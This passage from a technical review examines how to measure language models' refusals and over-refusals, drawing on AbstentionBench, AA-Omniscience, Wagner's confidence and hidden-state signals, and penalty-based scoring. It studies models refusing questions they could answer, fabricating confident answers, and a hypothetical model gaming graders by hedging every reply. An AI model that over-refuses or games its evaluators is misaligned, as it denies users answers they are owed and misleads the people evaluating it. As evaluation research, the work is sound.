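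The problem can be large. After An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B with their confidence reward, its accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so the original model got at least 10.6% of the questions wrong that the trained model got right. Their scoring table has no cell for these questions, because it allows only a wrong answer or an abstention where the original model was wrong. They acknowledge that their scores are suitable only for evaluating a model whose knowledge before training is available.

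The opposite problem arises when training destroys knowledge. If the original model could answer a question and the trained model can't, refusing is now the right response, but labels made before training mark it as an over-refusal.

The alternative is to test the trained model itself by requiring it to answer, as Pan and colleagues do for refused questions. This counts knowledge the model gained in training, but it also hides any damage training did. Guan and colleagues' supervised Qwen3-8B, which solved no Sudoku puzzles, might still fail them all if it had to answer. Its refusals would then look appropriate, even though the original model got 47% right.

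Forcing an answer can also fail if the model still refuses or guesses carelessly. A developer can check for this by forcing answers to questions the model had answered without being forced. If accuracy on those questions falls, the forced answers to refused questions probably understate how many the model could answer correctly.

Using both reference points is most informative. Suppose a trained model refuses 100 questions that the original model reliably answered correctly, but gets 60 of them right when it must answer. Those 60 are over-refusals that a better boundary could fix. The other 40 reflect lost knowledge or skill, so making the model less cautious would only turn those refusals into wrong answers.

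### Facts the model saw but can't recall

A model may fail because the fact was missing from its training data or because it can't recall a fact that was there, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish the two. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* separates these cases with a benchmark for Pythia-12B, whose pretraining data are public.

The benchmark uses questions from TriviaQA, and a question counts as answerable if a document in the pretraining data contains the answer. A program first searches for documents that contain both the answer and the main names in the question, and another language model checks up to 100 of them. If none is sufficient, a second search looks for documents with a similar meaning. The language model agreed with human annotators on 83% of its judgments, while the annotators agreed with each other on 90%. The test has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable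 ones.

This lets the researchers distinguish two abilities. Self-knowledge means refusing questions about facts that were never in the training data. Self-expression means giving the right answer when the fact was there. A model that fails at self-knowledge needs to refuse more, but one that fails at self-expression may need help recalling what it learned.

The researchers use this distinction to criticize Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule. They found that 94.7% of the questions the rule classed as unknown were answerable from Pythia's training data. But 94.7% of all the test questions are answerable, so randomly chosen questions would give the same result. The result shows that TriviaQA facts are common in the pretraining data, but not that the rule is especially bad at finding gaps in knowledge.

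If a fact appeared once in a model's training data but the model now gets the question wrong every time, the benchmark counts a refusal as a mistake, even though a refusal is better for the user than a wrong answer. The pass rate is therefore a better guide than the training data to whether the model should answer, though the training data help explain why it can't.

The benchmark's scores are a weak measure of refusal because so few of its questions should be refused. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions it gets right. Together they can be used to calculate how many questions each model answered. R-Tuning's precision of 39.07 and recall of 41.21 imply that it refused only about ten of the 11,266 questions. Its low scores therefore come from failing to recall facts and failing to refuse, and hardly at all from over-refusal.

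RETAIN, the researchers' own method, searches the pretraining data for a relevant document before answering, and refuses if it finds none. Its precision of 62.8 and recall of 54.9 imply that it refused about 1,950 questions. Since only 594 questions were unanswerable, it must have refused at least 1,350 answerable ones, or 13%. It still gave far more right answers than the other methods, because the documents helped it recall facts.

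### Plotting refusals against pass rates

The separation and the Refusal Index measure how well a model discriminates, while the break-even confidence specifies where it should start refusing. A plot of refusal rate against pass rate can show both. The following procedure is a proposal assembled from the methods above, not an established test:

1. Choose questions with a wide range of pass rates for the model.
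2. Require the trained model to answer each question many times, and record its pass rate.
3. Ask the same questions again under the prompt that users will encounter, with refusals allowed, and record how often the model refuses.
4. Group the questions by pass rate and plot the average refusal rate of each group.
5. Find the pass rate at which the curve crosses 50%, and measure how steeply it falls there.

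A simple way to summarize the plot is to fit a logistic curve,

refusal rate = 1 / (1 + exp(s(p − b))),

where p is the pass rate, b is the crossing point and s is the steepness. The table shows three hypothetical models, for a use in which the break-even confidence is 0.5.

| Boundary | Refused at pass rate 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed (b = 0.5, s = 15) | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
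| Shifted (b = 0.8, s = 15) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| Blurred (b = 0.5, s = 3) | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The well-placed curve is high on the left, drops steeply near the break-even confidence and is low on the right. The shifted curve is just as steep but drops at too high a confidence, so the model refuses most questions that it gets right 70% of the time. Changing the prompt, the refusal threshold or the reward may be enough to correct the shift. A shift in the other direction would cause under-refusal.

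The blurred curve crosses 50% in the right place but slopes gently, so the model refuses some questions it nearly always gets right and answers many it nearly always gets wrong. Moving the crossing point would reduce one error and increase the other, so the model needs to get better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. A flat line would mean that refusals were unrelated to the pass rate.

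Too few attempts can make a sharp boundary look blurred. If a question's true pass rate is 0.5, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of 0.16, which puts many questions in the wrong group. Fifty attempts reduce the error to 0.07. Repeating the second step with the original model would show how much of the change came from gains or losses in knowledge.

Reasoning models need one more test because they can decide whether to refuse after trying to solve the problem. A model that refuses exactly when its attempt has failed would refuse 90% of the time at a pass rate of 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9. This curve looks almost as blurred as the third row of the table, yet the model never gives a wrong answer or withholds a right one. Plotting the accuracy of the answers given at each pass rate would distinguish this model from one that refuses without checking its attempts. Accuracy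 would be 100% throughout for the first model and close to the pass rate for the second.

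## Which test questions reveal the boundary, and how do current models do?

Plotting refusals against pass rates works only with suitable questions. Some should have answers and some shouldn't, and the two kinds should look alike so that a model can't tell them apart by style. The test should also cover several reasons for declining, because a model that declines when a problem is missing a number may still make up facts about an obscure person. Evaluators also need a reliable way to tell a refusal from an answer.

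SelfAware, a 2023 dataset, takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a simple classifier using only the words in each question. Given one question of each kind, the classifier picked out the unanswerable one 87% of the time. A language model could therefore do well on SelfAware by reacting to vocabulary.

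Other test sets make closer matches. Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, one part of which replaces some nouns in real questions with invented words. This keeps the question's structure, but the invented word is a clue that the question is unanswerable. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions with supporting documents, and a program introduces flaws such as contradictions or missing facts at three levels of intensity. CREPE consists of real questions from one Reddit forum, about a quarter of which already rest on a false assumption. Wagner's word-based classifier scored only 59% on CREPE, where guessing would give 50%.

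Matched questions also let researchers limit needless refusals in advance. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, watch a model's reasoning for phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stop it when they become unusually dense. They found the phrases by comparing reasoning on 400 school mathematics problems with reasoning on the same problems after removing information. To set the limit for a particular model, they need only answerable problems. They record the highest density of these phrases in each of n problems and use the value ranked

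⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from the bottom, where α is the largest acceptable share of needless stops. With 99 problems and an α of 5%, the limit is the 95th value. The method then stops a new answerable problem at most 5% of the time, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the first 99. Not every such stop is an over-refusal, since the model might have got the problem wrong.

### AbstentionBench

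The broadest test comes from researchers at Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. They grouped the reasons for declining into six scenarios:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has a documented, agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as that leopards have wings.
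- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the background lacks a necessary detail, such as a number in a mathematics problem.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question is unclear, for instance because it doesn't say which country it is about.

Some of these labels go out of date. For the stale questions, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of a dataset and labeled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. A model trained in 2026 may know the new answer, so refusing would no longer be right.

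The researchers also made unanswerable versions of three mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. Some of the resulting questions are easy to recognize as unanswerable, such as a word problem with no story or numbers. OpenAI's o1 declined 95% of the altered problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 70% of those from the mathematics parts of MMLU.

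The table gives average results for some of the 20 models. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
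| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |

Model size made little difference. Reasoning training raised accuracy by 5 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama, but lowered abstention recall by 28 and 20 points respectively. Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training degraded abstention by 24%, which is apparently the average of these two drops in percentage points.

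The two reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it declined fewer unanswerable problems in one dataset and no more than before in another. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers cause the decline, but their clearest evidence, from DeepSeek R1 Distill, doesn't isolate reinforcement learning because that model learned by imitating a larger reasoning model. In another series of models, which the researchers could test after each stage of training, the final reinforcement stage lowered average recall by only one or two points. Shi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that such rewards cause the decline, because refusals almost vanished after reinforcement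 learning on solvable problems.

AbstentionBench provides less evidence about over-refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision, the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate, was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. They conclude that models rarely over-abstain, and they focus on recall. In a dataset with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a recall of 69% and a precision of 95% would mean that the model refused 3.6% of the answerable ones. That rate is low, but the researchers didn't isolate how much over-refusal training on synthetic refusals causes.

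All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a historical baseline. Developers can also train on these public datasets, and the researchers note that some of the models were trained on examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources.

### Why one confidence score isn't enough

Wagner tested whether the same signal can detect both unanswerable questions and answerable ones that the model would get wrong. He gave five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters up to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them answerable, and sorted the questions into three groups:

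- **Correct:** the question has an answer and the model got it right.
- **Wrong:** the question has an answer and the model got it wrong.
- **Unanswerable:** the question has no definite answer.

The models got between 28% and 42% of the answerable questions right.

Wagner compared answer confidence, based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, with the model's hidden state after it had read the question but before it answered. For each source, he trained one simple classifier to separate correct from wrong answers and another to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random pair of questions, one of each kind, in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5.

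| Signal and task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: correct or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence: answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state: correct or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state: answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but poorly whether the question was answerable. On a standardized scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so the last two were nearly the same. The answerability score from its hidden state averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups. It separated unanswerable questions from the rest but barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

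That grouping could have come from the labels, because the answerability classifier learned to treat correct and wrong answers as one class. Wagner therefore retrained it without the questions the models got wrong. The retrained classifier still placed those questions much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones.

A developer could still have the model refuse every low-confidence question, which would catch many unanswerable questions and many answerable ones it would get wrong. But its confidence in right answers overlaps with its confidence on unanswerable questions, so a strict threshold also blocks many right answers. Wagner measured this loss by requiring a system to answer no more than 15% of the unanswerable questions and no more than half of the answerable ones it would get wrong.

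With Llama-3.1-8B, a confidence threshold that met both limits kept only 5 of 16 right answers in the final test, an over-refusal rate of 69%. Requiring both high confidence and a high answerability score kept 12 (25% over-refusal), and a classifier that combined the signals into one score kept 13 (19%). Sixteen questions are too few to choose between the last two methods, but both results suggest that adding the answerability score reduces over-refusal. With Qwen2.5-14B, only the method with separate thresholds for the two signals met the limits, and it kept 8 of 17 right answers.

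The near-perfect answerability scores are due in large part to how SelfAware's questions are worded. The hidden-state classifiers scored only 0.69 to 0.73 on 500 CREPE questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones. Using confidence instead gave 0.50 to 0.58. When asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43.

Wagner also tested prompts that tell a model to point out false assumptions. The table gives the percentage of CREPE questions whose premise each model challenged. In the last two rows, only about 35% of the questions came with the instruction, chosen either at random or by the hidden-state classifier.

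| Who receives the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premise | Llama-3.1-8B: sound premise | Qwen2.5-7B: false premise | Qwen2.5-7B: sound premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| Random selection | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| Classifier's selection | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

Telling Qwen and Llama to look for false premises made them more likely to challenge questions, but no better at judging which ones were unsound. Given this instruction, Qwen challenged sound questions as often as unsound ones. Llama also challenged some sound questions, in one case wrongly claiming that Neosporin isn't an antibiotic.

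The classifier made Llama's challenges more precise, but by much less than the rough tripling Wagner claimed. When half the questions had false premises, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of the questions had false premises, as in CREPE as a whole, half of the challenges would be needless even with the classifier.

### Better on one axis, worse on the other

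Because the two abilities use different signals, a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Suppose a test has 50 unanswerable questions and 50 answerable ones that the model would get wrong. Before training, the model refuses 20 of the unanswerable questions and 30 of the answerable ones. After training on questions with missing facts, it refuses 45 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones. Appropriate refusals rise from 50 to 55, but wrong answers to the answerable questions rise from 20 to 40.

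Constructed unanswerable questions mainly train a model to judge whether a question has an answer, while hindsight refusals mainly train it to judge whether its own answer would be right. A developer who uses one kind of data therefore needs to test both abilities, and also test for over-refusal on questions the model can answer. Reporting results separately for these three groups of questions, as Wagner does, shows whether better results on one group come with worse results on another.

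### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. In 2025 they checked ten influential ones, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10 and can give "I don't know" partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an honest refusal below a fair answer that contains a false statement.

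A 2025 paper proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that the model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. A prompt could ask the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) develops the proposal under the name "open rubrics". It illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, because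 it could guess when the rule favored guessing.

In a test of a simple way to reduce errors, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question twice, then judged whether their two answers agreed. If the answers didn't agree, the model abstained. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced both wrong and right answers for all four models. Withholding answers can't produce new right ones, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to adopt this method.

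Stated penalties could also help measure over-refusal. An evaluator can first ask for a best guess with no penalty, then ask the same questions with a penalty for errors. A model over-refuses if it gets a question right in nearly every unpenalized attempt but refuses it at a confidence target of 50%. This is close to Pan and colleagues' two-pass method, but uses a scoring rule instead of an order to answer.

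The proposal works only if models can follow the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that open models' refusals didn't follow stated thresholds. One reason may be that models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROC values of 0.28 to 0.36. Reversing the ranking would give 0.64 to 0.72, so the reports still carry information. But a model that refused when its reported confidence was low would tend to refuse questions it could answer correctly and fabricate answers to others.

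*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports less extreme results. Models were usually less confident in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, though often still highly confident. A DeepSeek model at its low reasoning setting had nearly the same average confidence in both. In 38% of the comparison questions that model answered correctly, it had failed at least one of two questions testing the underlying facts. A correct answer to a question with few options is therefore weak evidence that refusing would have been a mistake.

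### AA-Omniscience and the newest results

AA-Omniscience applies a penalty to factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and they can't search the web. The main score is

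index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so refusals and partly correct answers earn zero. A model that answers everything and gets half right scores 0, as does one that refuses everything. The break-even confidence is 0.5, but the prompt doesn't state the size of the penalty.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right. This is close to an under-refusal rate. The test has no deliberately unanswerable questions, so it measures whether models recognize gaps in their knowledge, but not whether they notice a flawed question.

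The table shows percentages of all questions, calculated from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and index scores. The first four rows are from November 2025. The last is for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and comes from a secondary report by the website Live in the Future, which gives 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. OpenAI has since released newer models. The final column shows the score with a half-point penalty for each wrong answer, a change that Jackson and colleagues suggest for future versions.

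| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Index with half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | about 38 | about 5 | about 19 | about 38 |

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku beats GPT-5 when the penalty is a full point, but GPT-5 wins easily when it is half a point.

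GPT-5.5 gave far more right answers than GPT-5 and a smaller share of wrong ones. But when it didn't give a right answer, it was more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90% compared with 81%. Its improvement on this test came from knowing more. The two models' results may also reflect different reasoning settings.

AA-Omniscience publishes no over-refusal rate for any of these models. The K2 Team's report on its own models gives accuracy on the same benchmark and a score for avoiding hallucination, but neither measures over-refusal. The omission matters most for cautious models. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined about 60 of every 100 questions. If it could have answered a tenth of those correctly, it withheld 6 of the 22 correct answers it could have given, an over-refusal rate of 27%. If it could have answered none of them, the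 rate was zero, but its published scores would be the same. Making the model answer the questions it declined would show which case is closer to the truth.

### When the judge is wrong

SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and AbstentionBench all use a language model to classify responses, but the judges follow different rules for hedged answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces SimpleQA's grading instructions. In one example, the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the instructions count a reply that begins "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct.

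Jackson and colleagues give their judge a different kind of example, in which a model says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the judge must count the reply as not attempted. This reply offers two names instead of one answer, so the two rules don't strictly conflict, but many replies fall between these examples.

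AbstentionBench counts an answer with sufficient caveats as an abstention. A model that learned to add "but I'm not certain" to everything could therefore keep its SimpleQA accuracy while appearing to abstain much more often on AbstentionBench. AbstentionBench would count its correct but hedged answers to answerable questions as needless refusals, even though the user received the answer.

Judges also make plain mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues labeled 300 responses by hand, using half to develop their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and half to test it. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It missed 17% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the responses it called abstentions were answers. These figures imply that it mistook roughly 9% of real answers for abstentions.

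That error rate is hard to reconcile with the high precision reported for most models. If the judge mistook 9% of answers to answerable questions for refusals, a model with 69% recall on an evenly split dataset would have a measured precision of at most about 89%, even if it never over-refused. The hand-labeled sample may have contained unusually difficult cases, since the researchers selected it to include both the judge's successes and its failures.

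Another possible explanation is that the judge sees a label for whether the model should have abstained, along with each response. The judge is told that this label may be wrong, but it could still rely on the label in borderline cases, counting a hedged reply as an abstention when the question is labeled unanswerable and as an answer otherwise. This would raise both recall and precision and hide some over-refusals. Rerunning the judge without the label would measure the effect.
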